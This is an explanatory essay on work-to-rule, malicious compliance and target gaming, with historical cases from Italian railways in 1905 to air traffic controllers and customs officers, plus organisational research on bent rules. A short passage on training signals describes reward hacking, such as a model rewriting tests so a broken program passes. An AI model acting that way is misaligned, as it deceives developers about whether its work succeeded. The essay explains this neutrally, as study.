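# Work-to-rule and malicious compliance: how procedural rules are gamed

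## What work-to-rule, malicious compliance and target gaming are

Work-to-rule is a form of industrial action in which workers put pressure on an employer by following their written rules or contracts exactly and doing nothing more. The usual example comes from the railways. The railway company GSR (1933) required drivers and firemen to "satisfy themselves that the engine is in proper order" before setting out, but set no time for the check. A driver who walks round the engine for a minute and sees nothing wrong has obeyed the rule, and so has one who spends thirty minutes trying every fitting. In *The TTC and "Work to Rule"*, the Canadian labour lawyer Doorey (2011) explains that if every driver takes the longer time, the whole system falls hopelessly behind, as happened in Britain in the early 1970s.

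Malicious compliance is when an employee or official defeats a single order by carrying it out exactly. Target gaming can happen when an organisation manages by numbers instead of instructions, and people raise the number without doing the work it should reflect. In each case, someone satisfies the wording or the figure, but whoever set it does not get what they wanted.

### Neighbouring forms of industrial action

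A strike is fairly easy to distinguish from other industrial action. The labour lawyers Otto Kahn-Freund and Bob Hepple, quoted in McAlpine and Cabrelli's *Industrial Action and Statutory Immunities* (2020), gave it two elements: work ceases completely, and the workers act in concert. Strikers leave the premises and lose their wages, whereas people working to rule turn up and do their jobs. This is much of the appeal of working to rule, particularly where the law forbids strikes. Doorey discusses Toronto transit workers who had hinted at a work-to-rule in case the province took away their right to strike. Statistics Netherlands' *Other forms of industrial action* uses working hours to make the distinction. It counts as "other" action anything employees do to enforce their demands without reducing their working time, even if they do only part of the work or do it less well. The same dispute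 can fall into both categories, since milder action may escalate into a strike.

In a go-slow (Americans say "slowdown"), staff perform their duties but try to lower their output, according to NHS Employers' *Industrial action and picketing*, a guide for managers in the British health service. They can do this without using any rules. In 2011, for example, right-handed engineers at the airline Qantas began using their tools with their left hands, which no regulation required. Workers who follow the rule book may be just as slow, but they can point to a text their employer wrote. Americans often call both a "slowdown", which obscures this difference.

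An overtime ban is a collective refusal to work beyond normal hours. Whether it breaks the contract depends on whether the contract requires overtime. Unions often include such a ban in a work-to-rule. *The law on industrial action*, public guidance from Britain's conciliation service, Acas, defines working to rule as refusing work that is optional under the contract, and gives overtime as the example. That definition is too narrow to cover the railway case, where the drivers did what the rules required but did it slowly.

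In a sick-out, workers agree to call in sick on the same day, pretending to be ill. Police officers, who cannot legally strike in many places, have done this often enough that it has a nickname, "blue flu". A sick-out empties the workplace much as a strike does.

"Quiet quitting", a phrase that spread on the video platform TikTok in 2022, describes an employee who does what the job description requires and no more. It resembles work-to-rule, but the employee acts alone and makes no demand. Kahn-Freund and Hepple held that parallel acts by isolated individuals do not make a strike, and the same test is useful for separating quiet quitting from work-to-rule. Quiet quitters are usually protecting their free time or avoiding burnout, and their employer may never notice the change.

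### Withheld extras and enforced rules

Work-to-rule combines two tactics. Workers can stop doing extra work that is unpaid or not required, and they can strictly follow rules that everybody normally relaxes. Under NHS Employers' definition, staff do no more than the contractual minimum, and they may also follow safety and other regulations "precisely and meticulously", so that work slows down.

Vancouver bus drivers' action in September 2026 was almost entirely a withdrawal of extras. Their union, Unifor (2026), announced that they would start taking the breaks due to them at the end of a route, which they had been giving up to make up lost time. The buses kept running, and the union expected delays on a limited number of routes. UNISON's leaflet for health workers, *Action Short of Strike*, also consists mostly of withdrawn extras. Members are to take every contractual break, work no unpaid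 hours and stop covering for absent cleaners, porters and clerks. One item, the instruction to work "strictly to health and safety protocols", involves following rules strictly instead.

South Korea's railway workers combined the two tactics in a campaign planned for 26 November to 4 December 2026. They would refuse overtime and keep strictly to safety and other regulations, so drivers, for example, would not speed up to recover lost time, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized rail workers to launch work-to-rule campaign Thursday* (2026). In both Vancouver and Korea, the timetable had come to rely on drivers making up for delays, by giving up some of their rest in Vancouver and by driving faster in Korea. Workers outside transport also work to rule. Members of the union Siptu were doing so in 30 Irish hospitals at the end of September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *More than 100,000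 public sector workers to begin industrial action on Wednesday* (2026).

Withholding extra work and enforcing neglected rules leave an employer with different problems. When workers withhold extras, the employer discovers how much it relied on effort that no contract secured, and it can hire more people or pay for the hours. When workers enforce neglected rules, the employer discovers that the operation cannot run properly if everyone follows the rule book. More staff may help a little, but the real remedy is to rewrite the rules or admit which ones were never meant to be followed to the letter. Managers can find that awkward to put in writing when the rules concern safety. Thompsons Solicitors' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* reports that the Privy Council in London drew a similar distinction in a dispute over dock overtime in Bermuda. The judges treated obstructive performance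 of duties within a contract as capable of being industrial action, but not refusal to do things outside it.

Workers on a work-to-rule also follow the rules less fully than the name suggests. According to the summary of the case *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, British railwaymen in 1972 read some rules very literally and ignored others, including the rule that staff should make every effort to keep trains moving and prevent avoidable delay. A large rule book nearly always contains a general duty like this, so anyone who claims to be following every rule has to account for that duty too.

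### Malicious compliance and literal compliance

Malicious compliance means carrying out an order or a rule literally while knowing that this defeats its purpose. One person can do it alone, without a union or a demand. When a group of American firefighters were ordered to wear breathing apparatus they did not want, they wore it on their backs but did not use it. This complied with the order but made them less efficient than they would have been without the equipment, and a second order had to state that firefighters must both wear the gear and use it.

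Whether compliance is malicious depends on what the person knows and intends. Two train drivers might each spend thirty minutes on their engines, one because they are newly qualified and afraid of missing a fault, the other because they want the train to leave late. Timing them would not distinguish them, but only the second is complying maliciously. Literal compliance is a more useful, neutral term for the conduct itself, and means keeping to the wording of a rule whatever its purpose. A timid clerk can comply literally, and so can a newcomer who doesn't know what a form is for. The difference has mattered in court. In the 1972 railway case, Lord Denning held that the drivers were in the wrong because of their purpose in taking so long. It also matters for computer programs. A program's output can show that it kept to the letter of an instruction, but calling the program malicious would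 require a quite different kind of evidence.

"Defeats its purpose" needs care because a rule may have a different purpose from the organisation that issues it. A driver who inspects an engine for half an hour instead of a minute does not frustrate the inspection rule, since the engine is, if anything, safer. The delay disrupts the railway's wider business of running trains. Hansard (1972), the record of the British Parliament, reports the MP Reginald Paget making roughly this point in April of that year. He argued that most of the rules in question rested on safety, that the House of Commons knew only that applying them strictly had proved "extremely inconvenient", and that the public would be in grave danger if railwaymen could no longer work by them. The firefighters, by contrast, frustrated the purpose of the order itself. Much work-to-rule resembles the railway case, in which each rule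 achieves its purpose but following all of them takes more time and effort than the organisation can spare.

### Rules, purposes and standards

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why a rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. Most later writers start from his account. He treats a rule as a generalisation that picks out a class of cases and lays down what must happen in them. Behind the rule is a justification, which is the good that the rule-maker hopes to secure or the harm to avoid. In Schauer's example, a restaurant owner puts up a "no dogs" sign after a dog runs about, barks and begs for food. The owner wants to spare the customers annoyance, and the sign mentions dogs because dogs, as a class, make annoyance more likely, although some dogs do not.

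The no-dogs rule is over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases it should not, such as a guide dog that would have slept quietly under the table. It is also under-inclusive, meaning it misses cases it should cover, such as a customer who shouts into a phone all through dinner.

Schauer argues that a waiter who always looked past the sign to its purpose would not be following a rule, even if doing so seems sensible. The sign would be only a rule of thumb, a useful reminder with no force of its own. A rule makes a difference to what people do only if they treat its generalisation as binding even in some cases where it fails to serve its justification, which Schauer calls entrenchment. Entrenchment produces some wrong results, but it also makes decisions predictable, saves people from thinking each one through afresh, and limits the power of people whose judgement the rule-maker does not trust.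 If the waiter is a poor judge of dogs, following the sign may well produce fewer mistakes overall than relying on the waiter's discretion, although some of the sign's mistakes will look stupid.

If this is right, careful drafting can narrow the gap that literal compliance exploits but can't close it. Closing it would mean letting people consult the rule's purpose in every case, and then the rule would no longer bind. People who want to cause trouble can diligently apply the rule to cases it should never have covered, while those who want to escape it can do the harm it was meant to prevent without breaching its wording, which is what people ordinarily mean by using a loophole.

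Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the required conduct in advance ("55 miles per hour"), from standards, which leave it to judgement ("a reasonable speed"). A motorist doing 54 in thick fog keeps the rule but breaks the standard, while one doing 60 on a dry, empty road may break the rule but meet the standard. Whoever writes a rule does most of the thinking once, beforehand. With a standard, the motorist has to think at the time, and whoever judges the motorist has to think again afterwards. Standards can therefore follow a purpose more closely, but they take more effort to apply and give less warning of what will count as a breach.

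Workers can exploit a standard by following it literally, just as they can a rule. The engine inspection clause is in a rule book, but it is really a standard, because "satisfy themselves" and "proper order" specify no minutes and no list of parts. Drivers must judge how thorough to be, and a driver in dispute with the railway can take a very long time. Somebody can ask afterwards whether half an hour was reasonable. The same question doesn't arise for a motorist who kept to 55, because the speed limit is an exact number.

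### Proxies, targets and training signals

A rule's wording and a performance figure are both proxies, meaning measurable or checkable stand-ins for what somebody wants. Target gaming means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the score should track. For example, factories judged on a monthly completion figure have turned away raw materials at the end of the month to make the figure come out right, at the expense of their customers and total production. The plant manager was not following an instruction to the letter, because a target specifies a result and leaves the means open, whereas a rule about conduct specifies the means without guaranteeing the result. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone uses it to control behaviour. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark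 about monetary policy in 1975. Completions, for instance, may have been a fair guide to how the plant was doing until bonuses depended on them. This loose version of the law does not specify how far or how fast the measure fails, and later authors have offered more formal versions.

People who train AI models also have to choose what to score. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the reward is a number that a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns to an attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The word "reward" need not imply that the model wants or enjoys anything. The feedback from these scores, called the training signal, is also a proxy, because developers can score only what they have some way of checking. An outcome-based training signal scores results. For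 example, a model that writes software might get 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of how it got there. A rule-based training signal scores conduct, such as whether the model followed the prescribed steps and left the test files alone. The two signals can score the same attempt differently. If a model rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes, and the grader runs the rewritten version, the model gets full marks for the outcome but fails on conduct. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the developers meant it to encourage. Conversely, a signal that scored only conduct would give full marks to a model that followed every prescribed step but delivered a program that does not work.

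## Disruption by the rule book, from the Italian railways in 1905 to the 1980s

### Italy, 1905

Italian railwaymen carried out one of the first large work-to-rules at the end of February 1905. Their grievances were much older. From 1885 the state owned the lines and the trains but leased them to three companies, under contracts that either side could end after twenty years. *Conditions of Railway Labor in Italy* (Einaudi, 1900) explains that the companies saved on staff because they paid the running costs. On the Adriatic system the number of employees per mile fell from 12.5 in 1885 to 10.4 in 1897. Drivers there complained of working 21 hours at a stretch, and drivers on the Mediterranean system complained of working up to 36. The companies disputed this, but some government inspectors found engine crews working 15 to 20 hours.

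In early 1905, with the contracts about to run out, the government proposed to run the railways itself. Its bill offered the staff some improvements but took away their right to strike. According to *In Italië* (1905), Jacques Mesnil's article in the Flemish monthly *Ontwaking*, the bill would also have punished any three people who agreed to disrupt the service, even if only by the "cunning application of the regulations". Organisers would have faced one to six months in prison if they failed and up to a year if they succeeded.

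According to a 1905 cable from Rome in Otago Witness' *Trades and Labour*, the law already forbade railwaymen to strike. Both accounts may be right. Einaudi wrote in 1900 that Italian workers could in theory strike, but that the government regarded railwaymen as servants of the state, put them under a kind of military discipline and declared their strikes criminal. The bill would have removed any doubt that their strikes were illegal.

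The railwaymen chose rules that most people had stopped noticing. Ticket clerks could give change only up to a fifth of the fare, and had to stop selling tickets five minutes before departure. The French syndicalist (revolutionary trade unionist) Émile Pouget, in his pamphlet *Le Sabotage* of about 1910, quotes a reporter who watched the clerks. A passenger offered ten francs for a ticket costing 4.50, and the clerk read him the regulation and sent him away to find the exact money. Eight passengers in ten had the same trouble. When the window closed after 25 minutes, barely thirty people had tickets.

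Staff stopped all shunting twenty minutes before a train was due, instead of waiting, as they normally did, until the previous station announced it. A man on foot had to accompany every shunting engine, which limited its speed to five kilometres an hour. One guard in Rome refused to leave until the carriages were in the order Article 293 required, with fixed and sprung buffers alternating. The deputy stationmaster told him he was perfectly right and that it would take a day. The driver of the same train refused to start with the pressure gauge at four because the rules required five, although drivers usually let the pressure build up on the way. The train reached Civitavecchia nearly three hours late, on a journey that normally took two hours.

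These delays spread because a train that can't leave a platform keeps the next one out. The reporter bound for Civitavecchia passed six trains standing two kilometres outside Rome. The Otago Witness reports that the 13-mile journey from Rome to Frascati took seven hours, longer than it would have taken to walk. Pouget's reporters were writing to amuse, and some of their dialogue is surely polished, but Mesnil describes the same ticket rules and says the railways had to cancel half their trains and refuse all freight except express goods.

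The companies fought back fairly effectively. Senato del Regno's *Tornata del 2 marzo 1905* (1905), the record of an Italian Senate sitting on about the sixth day of the campaign, lists their measures as described by the public works minister, Tedesco. They had issued official interpretations of the regulations, fined undisciplined staff, paid bonuses to keen ones, transferred the ringleaders and put inspectors on the night expresses. That morning nearly all the trains from Rome had left on time. Senator Rossi was less impressed, because the companies had improved the service partly by cancelling so many trains. Senator Colombo asked why the government had not simply suspended the articles that experience had shown to be useless and dangerous "when applied to the letter".

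By then the men were turning from passenger trains to freight, because the public was furious with them. Soon afterwards the government resigned. The prime minister cited ill health, but Mesnil, who sided with the railwaymen, thought this was an excuse. The victory did not last. The next government, under Alessandro Fortis, introduced a bill that gave railwaymen the status of public officials and treated any who stopped work as having resigned, and the railwaymen responded with an ordinary general strike, as Puglielli (2016) recounts in *Battaglie e vittorie*. While the strike was still going on, a Senate commission recommended the bill without conditions, and it became law.

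### Austrian "passive resistance" and Pouget's account

Pouget reports that at an international congress of transport workers in Milan in June 1906, the Austrian delegate Josef Tomschik said the Italians had been clumsy to include passenger trains in their campaign. He argued that railways earn their money mainly from goods, and that if freight piles up until it blocks the passenger trains as well, travellers blame the management.

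Tomschik also thought the tactic harder than a strike, because supervisors stood over the men all day giving orders and could dismiss them at any moment for refusing. By his account, at most one employee in ten knew the regulations, colleagues who took no part had to do extra work, and train crews lost the part of their pay that depended on distance. On pay he disagreed with Mesnil, who had less practical experience and had listed keeping one's wages among the advantages of working to rule.

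Austrian railwaymen called the tactic "passive resistance". Tomschik dated its first use to 1895, but the campaign that made the union well known came in the autumn of 1905. *Novi vspehi* (1908), an article in a Slovene railway union's paper in Trieste, reports that the government then met some demands at once and promised to meet others within three years, and that the union won recognition as the railwaymen's official representative. When the government was slow to keep its promises, staff on the private railways began again in October 1907. Two New Zealand papers printed what looks like the same cable from Vienna, reporting that 70,000 employees had started a "passive resistance strike" for higher wages. *Passive Resistance Strike* (1907) put the claim at £230,000 a year, and the Gisborne Times' *Strike of Railway Workers* (1907) put it at £200,000. Pouget says that the strike lasted about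 a fortnight and that the companies gave in.

On the state railways the unions negotiated instead, and Tomschik, now a member of parliament, helped lead their delegation. By October 1908, just before the three years ran out, they had obtained a 52-hour week for about 13,000 workshop staff, and the ministry had raised its offer for workers' wages from 2.5 to 3 million crowns. A union paper had good reason to present these gains favourably, but the Austrians still seem to have gained more from working to rule than the Italians did, perhaps because they used it to seek better pay and hours, which an employer can concede in part.

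Pouget called all this "sabotage in reverse". His pamphlet is mostly about ordinary sabotage, such as slow work, spoiled goods and disabled machines, but he included excessive care because it also costs the employer money. He also counted cooks who prepare every dish properly and serve generous portions at the owner's expense. His favourite example of obstruction came from Leipzig, where clerks at the big publishing houses wanted a minimum wage of 110 marks a month. Their employers hoped to drag out the talks until the slack season. Shortly before New Year 1908 the clerks began counting invoices several times and packing parcels with the greatest care, and large numbers of books did not go out. The employers gave way the next day. Pouget insisted that sabotage should hurt the employer and never the consumer. The Leipzig clerks fit this principle much better than the Italian railwaymen, whose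 obstruction first hurt passengers queuing for tickets.

In a popular story, French railwaymen who were unable to strike stopped at every bridge so that the whole crew could inspect it, because a regulation told drivers to make sure that bridges were safe. The story usually comes without a date, a railway line or the text of the regulation, so it can't be checked. Pouget, who would have been delighted with it, wrote that, unless he was mistaken, nobody in France had practised obstruction so far. He may have missed a local case, and French crews may have done it later, but without a primary source the story is best treated as a legend. A pamphlet from the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), an American syndicalist union, contains a different French story that is equally hard to check, in which a union advised stationmasters to obey the rule book to the letter after one of them took the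 blame for an accident at "one station in France".

There is better evidence for the complaint behind the IWW's tale. Italian railwaymen told the public in 1905 that after every accident their employers brought out the rule book to blame some employee who had broken it, and that the employers now wanted to punish them for following it. This was a fair description of how the rules worked, whether or not it excused the delays. Managers tolerated breaches while the trains ran, but staff bore the risk of being blamed for them.

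### Britain and New Zealand, 1920 to 1965

The New Zealand Herald's *Novel Form of Strike* (1920) shows that working to rule could still be presented as new fifteen years later. London railwaymen's branches with 50,000 members had resolved to "work to rule" until they received the full extra pound a week they were demanding, and branches in Liverpool, Manchester, Glasgow and Carlisle had passed similar resolutions. One rule in their 300-page rule book required guards to get word from the stationmaster that all was right before starting a train, and to see that every door was shut. The union's officials did not support the plan. The report predicted chaos and comic opera at the London stations, but it appeared before any chaos had occurred, so it is evidence only of what people expected from the rule book.

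The tactic spread beyond transport to the British postal service in January 1962, when the Union of Post Office Workers worked to rule against the government's "pay pause", a freeze on public sector wages that had begun the previous summer. Staff carried out in full the many small checks in sorting and counter work that they normally hurried through, and mail piled up. The union called off the action after about a month with the pause still in force, and the government ended the pause that spring. The work-to-rule had delayed many letters, but the union's real dispute was with the Treasury, which could wait out the disruption.

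In July 1965, a New Zealand union leader said that a new railway dispute might turn out like the postal campaign. The Press of Christchurch, in *A.S.R.S. Men Decide To Work To Rules* (1965), reported that 1,000 members of the local branch of the railway union would follow the traffic code strictly. They objected that the railways planned to hire youths from borstal, a prison for young offenders, but refused to amend a rule that stood in the way of rehabilitating railwaymen who had committed an offence. "If the department wants the regulations obeyed, we will obey them strictly," the leader said. The paper expected goods trains in the South Island to be delayed by up to eight or nine hours and passenger expresses by an hour at most, roughly the balance Tomschik had recommended.

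### Operation Air Safety, July 1968

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, and the further apart they keep them, the fewer they can land. In January 1968 a group of controllers in the New York area founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, PATCO. By the end of June it had well over 5,000 members. Its members worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and federal employees could not lawfully strike.

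On 3 July PATCO's president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety", according to the FAA's official chronology, reprinted in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008). Rock said that FAA supervisors were breaking the agency's own separation standards to fit in more traffic, and that from now on his members would "go by the procedures in the manual". His members considered the customary spacing unsafe and claimed only to be applying the safe spacing that the FAA had already set.

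Near New York, 1,927 aircraft took off or landed late on 19 July, some by three hours, and the delays spread to other big airports. In the chronology, which Brown (2007) also quotes in an earlier *FAA History Lesson*, the FAA acknowledged that PATCO's slowdown had made matters worse. But it said the root cause was an "inadequate and long-neglected" system of airports and air traffic control that could not handle the summer's tourist traffic.

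The FAA put little blame on its controllers, which is a little surprising for an employer, but a journalist at the time largely agreed. Graham's *Crowded Skies*, a Financial Times article reprinted in August 1968, reported that the FAA had looked hard for controllers who were deliberately going slow and had found only one or two, whom it moved to other jobs. The FAA had not increased the number of controllers for about five years up to the spring of 1967, and the existing ones were working six-day weeks. The three New York airports had handled 3,588 take-offs and landings on 3 July, the day of Rock's announcement. Oscar Bakke, one of the FAA's main planners, had predicted a breakdown that summer because a system close to saturation may seem to run smoothly until a small extra load brings it down.

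An invented example shows how following the manual can delay aircraft. Suppose that aircraft approach a single runway at 150 knots (150 nautical miles an hour) and that controllers customarily space them 2.5 nautical miles apart. One lands every minute, or 60 an hour. If the manual requires 3 nautical miles, only 150/3, or 50, can land each hour. Now suppose that 55 arrive every hour. They can all land with the customary spacing, but with the manual's spacing five more are left waiting each hour. After six hours 30 are circling, and the next to arrive must wait 36 minutes for them to land at 50 an hour.

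| Arrivals per hour | Queue and wait after six hours, 2.5 miles apart | Queue and wait after six hours, 3 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | none | none |
| 55 | none | 30 aircraft, 36 minutes |
| 65 | 30 aircraft, 30 minutes | 90 aircraft, 108 minutes |

An extra half mile between aircraft makes no difference on a quiet day, but near capacity it determines whether a queue forms. When traffic exceeds what even the customary spacing can handle, passengers wait whatever the controllers do, and following the manual makes the wait much longer. The queue also remains after the rush ends. If arrivals drop to 40 an hour, a runway that can land 50 needs three hours to clear 30 waiting aircraft.

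Real traffic is worse than this, because aircraft do not arrive at even intervals. On an ordinary day, according to Graham, 14 aircraft were due to leave Kennedy airport at the same time, which built in a half-hour delay. Congestion also spread west, and one delay at Kennedy kept a plane from leaving Los Angeles. When New York could accept only 20 aircraft an hour from the Cleveland control centre and Cleveland had 30 to send, ten stayed on the ground there, took up space, and forced Cleveland to restrict traffic from further west.

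New York in 1968 probably resembled the bottom row of the table. That summer the FAA proposed limiting Kennedy to 80 take-offs and landings an hour, while Time's *Aviation* reported evening peaks of 128 there. The comparison is rough because the limit assumed instrument conditions, and the airport could handle more in clear weather. Hourly quotas came into force at five airports in June 1969, and the FAA later noted that the share of delayed aircraft had fallen substantially. This supports its view that the delays came from too much traffic for too few runways, although it was also training more controllers in those years.

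But the controllers' view can also be true. If supervisors routinely let aircraft fly closer together than the standard allowed, the airlines' schedules depended on landings the rules did not permit. The shortage of capacity explains why supervisors allowed this, which in turn hid the shortage. The controllers' view would also explain why the FAA found so few culprits, because a controller who keeps aircraft exactly the required distance apart appears to be doing the job properly.

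PATCO had less success with sick-outs and strikes than with working by the manual. In June 1969 hundreds of controllers called in sick, and the FAA suspended 80 of them, according to FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. About 3,000 joined a longer sick-out in March 1970. The government treated it as an illegal strike and went to court, and heavy fines on the union ended it after 17 days. The FAA then suspended nearly 1,000 controllers and fired 52. Slowdowns remained a powerful tactic. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the cost of a single day's slowdown at Chicago's O'Hare airport in August 1980 at almost $1 million in fuel alone. A year later nearly 13,000 controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed the 11,350 or so who did not return. The FAA could identify the strikers by their absence, whereas in 1968 it had been able to attribute deliberate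 delay to only one or two people.

### Japan in 1973 and the Alpine border in 1984

Japanese law also banned strikes on the national railways, and the unions there developed *junpō tōsō*, the "law-abiding struggle". Drivers slowed down or stopped wherever the safety rules gave them grounds to, for instance at cautionary signals that they would normally have passed with less caution. In the spring of 1973 the unions were pressing their annual wage claims and wanted the right to strike restored. Tokyo's commuter lines normally ran close to capacity, so a few minutes lost by each train left thousands of people stranded on the platforms.

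On 13 March passengers at Ageo, a commuter town north of Tokyo, lost patience, attacked the trains and wrecked the station. On the evening of 24 April a second riot broke out at Akabane, in the north of the capital, and spread to dozens of other stations. The Italian railwaymen of 1905 had also faced angry passengers, but not violence on this scale. The unions did not get the right to strike, and an illegal eight-day strike to demand it in late 1975 also failed.

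Customs officers are in a stronger position than train drivers, because a border crossing works only if they leave most vehicles unsearched. In February 1984 Italian officers, and then French ones, began checking lorries and their papers in full at the Alpine crossings between the two countries. The French call this a *grève du zèle*, a strike of zeal. Long lines of lorries formed near the Mont Blanc tunnel, and the drivers, who had no part in the dispute, blocked the road in protest. Within days drivers were blocking main roads across much of France during the winter holidays.

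The governments' eventual answer was more drastic than anything the Italian senators had considered in 1905, when Colombo wanted to suspend a few articles of the rule book. In July 1984 France and West Germany agreed at Saarbrücken to relax checks on their common border, and a year later they signed the Schengen Agreement with the Benelux countries, which set out to abolish such checks altogether. The governments had larger reasons for this, above all the wish for a common European market, but the blockades had helped to make border delays a top priority.

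## Why organisations depend on rules being bent: research from the 1940s onward

Factories, like the Alpine border crossings, keep running because people do not apply every rule in full. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the rules that managers and unions agree on usually differ so much from how the work is really done that following them to the letter slows production drastically.

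Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in 1938 that informal arrangements always arise inside a formal organisation and that it cannot operate without them, according to *Organizations* by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who obeyed too much because they had come to value the rules for their own sake, which he called the displacement of goals. These officials followed the rules sincerely, not as a protest. Researchers only gradually worked out why sensible people break rules every day with their supervisors' knowledge.

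### Leniency as a bargain: the gypsum plant

From 1948 to 1951 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner and a team of students studied a gypsum mine and wallboard factory in upstate New York. Gouldner published the results in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). Under the former manager, called Old Doug in the book, discipline was relaxed. Workers could change jobs within the plant, do private repairs in working hours and recover from injuries in the sample room, where the work was light. In return they were loyal and cooperative. Gouldner called this arrangement the "indulgency pattern".

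Old Doug died in 1948. His successor, Peele, brought in new rules, formal warnings and closer supervision, and ended the private repairs. Two years after the researchers arrived, when Peele had already been replaced, the workers began a wildcat strike (a strike without the union's approval).

Gouldner sorted the plant's rules by who supported them. Nobody supported or kept the mock rules, such as the ban on smoking, which people observed only when the safety inspector came round, according to Burawoy (1982) in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*. The safety rules were representative rules, which managers and workers had agreed on together and both wanted kept. One side imposed punishment-centred rules, such as the rule against absenteeism, on the other and backed them with penalties. Workers could impose rules too, for instance by holding supervisors to safety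 requirements.

A union planning a work-to-rule at this plant would have gained little from the representative rules, because people already followed them. It would have needed written rules that people ignored. Safety rules can fall into either group. Most of the neglected rules on the railways also concerned safety, but the staff had not helped to write them.

Neglected rules were also useful to supervisors, because a foreman can do a worker a favour by overlooking a rule only if the rule exists. Gouldner compared such rules to gambling chips that the company gave supervisors to trade for cooperation they could not order, such as extra effort on a bad day. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* (1964), considered this Gouldner's best insight. He pointed out that workers, like supervisors, can either ignore a rule or insist on it, and they insist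 when they work to rule.

Rules also show workers the least they can do. Once a rule sets when to clock in and what counts as a day's output, someone who resents the firm knows exactly how little they can safely do. One of Gouldner's workers said he would clock in and out on the dot, but nobody could tell how much he did in between. A supervisor who sees people doing the minimum watches them more closely, which they resent, and the firm then writes impersonal rules to reduce the tension over supervision. The new rules set out the minimum even more clearly. Gouldner thought such rules relieved day-to-day tension but preserved its cause.

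Burawoy doubts that managers can choose leniency as freely as Gouldner implied. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the indulgency pattern. Burawoy attributes this to $1.5 million of new machinery, stiffer competition after the war, and unemployment that weakened the workers' position. He also objects that Gouldner built whole types of organisation out of single rules. Managers and workers may well agree about safety, but agreeing on a fair day's work is much harder. Burawoy's criticism seems right, but it doesn't refute the idea that leniency was part of a bargain. It means a firm under pressure may withdraw its leniency even when it still needs what workers gave in return.

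### A forbidden tool in an aircraft factory

The bent rules at the gypsum plant were mostly about discipline. In *Crime and Punishment in the Factory*, Bensman and Gerver (1963) examined a rule about the product itself, in an American factory that built military aircraft. One of them had worked on its wing assembly line for a year.

Workers there had to pass bolts through holes in a wing plate and into nuts that an earlier crew had fixed behind it. The small errors allowed at each earlier step added up, so a hole and its nut sometimes didn't align. The approved remedy was to take apart the earlier work and redo it, but it was quicker to use a tap, a very hard steel screw that cuts new threads in the nut at a slight angle so that the bolt goes in.

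The factory had good reasons to forbid this. Aircraft nuts are made to grip the bolt so that vibration can't shake it loose, and cutting new threads in a nut destroys that grip. Tapping also hides the misalignment from everyone who handles the wing later. Using a tap was the worst offence against workmanship in the plant, and the factory could dismiss a worker just for having one. Yet at least half of the workers whose jobs might call for a tap owned one, and experienced mechanics had four or five in different sizes.

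An invented example shows how much time the tap could save. If a wing has 1,000 bolts and one in 50 does not line up, the crew has 20 bad bolts to fix. This takes 20 minutes with the tap, at a minute per nut, or ten hours without it, at half an hour per bolt to redo the earlier work. A crew that put its taps away and followed the rule would have held up the whole line.

Foremen were responsible for output as well as quality, and they regulated tapping more than they prevented it. Newcomers learned from experienced workers, and sometimes from the foreman, to try everything else first, to tap neatly, and never to let an Air Force inspector see it. The factory's own inspectors mostly ignored it. Occasionally the foreman gave a stern lecture, and workers were careful for a few days before they began using their taps again. A worker who tapped too readily got a reputation for poor work, so tapping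 was governed by an unwritten rule even though it was officially forbidden.

Bensman and Gerver argued that an organisation has no single goal for workers to reject, whereas many sociologists of the time would have said that these workers had rejected the organisation's goals, or had accepted its goals but not its means. The Air Force wanted sound wings, the foreman wanted wings on time, and the mechanic wanted to keep his job and his reputation. Each could tolerate the tap as long as nobody had to admit to it. This also explains why the ban stayed in force. It let the factory assure its customer that it did not tap nuts, kept the practice within limits, and gave managers somebody to blame if a wing failed.

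### Why no rule book can be complete

Some better rules would have helped, but a rule book can't cover everything, for several reasons. Economists later built models of contracts on the same assumption.

Organisations depend on rules being bent partly because somebody has to decide what a rule requires in each case. Adding a rule for how to decide doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to apply that rule too. In *The Practicalities of Rule Use* (1970), the sociologist Don Zimmerman described an American public assistance office where receptionists assigned applicants to caseworkers in a fixed rotation. When one interview ran on and the next applicant for that caseworker faced a long wait, a receptionist switched the order and sent the applicant to another caseworker. The staff did not regard this as breaking the rule. They thought any competent person would see that the rotation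 was meant to get people through the office fairly and promptly, and they judged whether someone had followed it by that result. A receptionist working to rule would have kept the applicant waiting and could have cited the rotation in defence.

Rules can also conflict, because organisations tend to write them one at a time, often after an accident. Suppose a workshop has a fire and orders its doors kept shut. Later somebody faints from solvent fumes, and the workshop orders the doors kept open whenever solvent is in use. Each rule makes sense on its own, but nobody can obey both while using solvent. Checking for such conflicts soon becomes impractical, since a book of 300 rules contains 44,850 pairs. Even compatible rules can take more time than workers have, since ten three-minute checks do not fit into a twenty-minute turnaround. Blau and colleagues list incompatible instructions among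 the reasons why practice in an organisation never quite matches the official version.

British railway shunters sometimes had to break a safety rule to do their job. Wagons had crushed many of them, so the rule book forbade them to stand between two wagons that were coming together. They had to wait until both had stopped before going in to couple them. But some couplings were too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed, which happened only at the moment of contact. Reason, Parker and Lawton (1998), in *Organizational Controls and Safety*, point out that shunters could join those wagons only by standing where the rule forbade it. Each new prohibition had narrowed what shunters were allowed to do, until the permitted actions no longer covered everything the job required. Dutch railwaymen also found the rules hard to reconcile with the work. When Elling (1991) surveyed them, 95 per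 cent thought that nobody who kept to the rules could finish in time.

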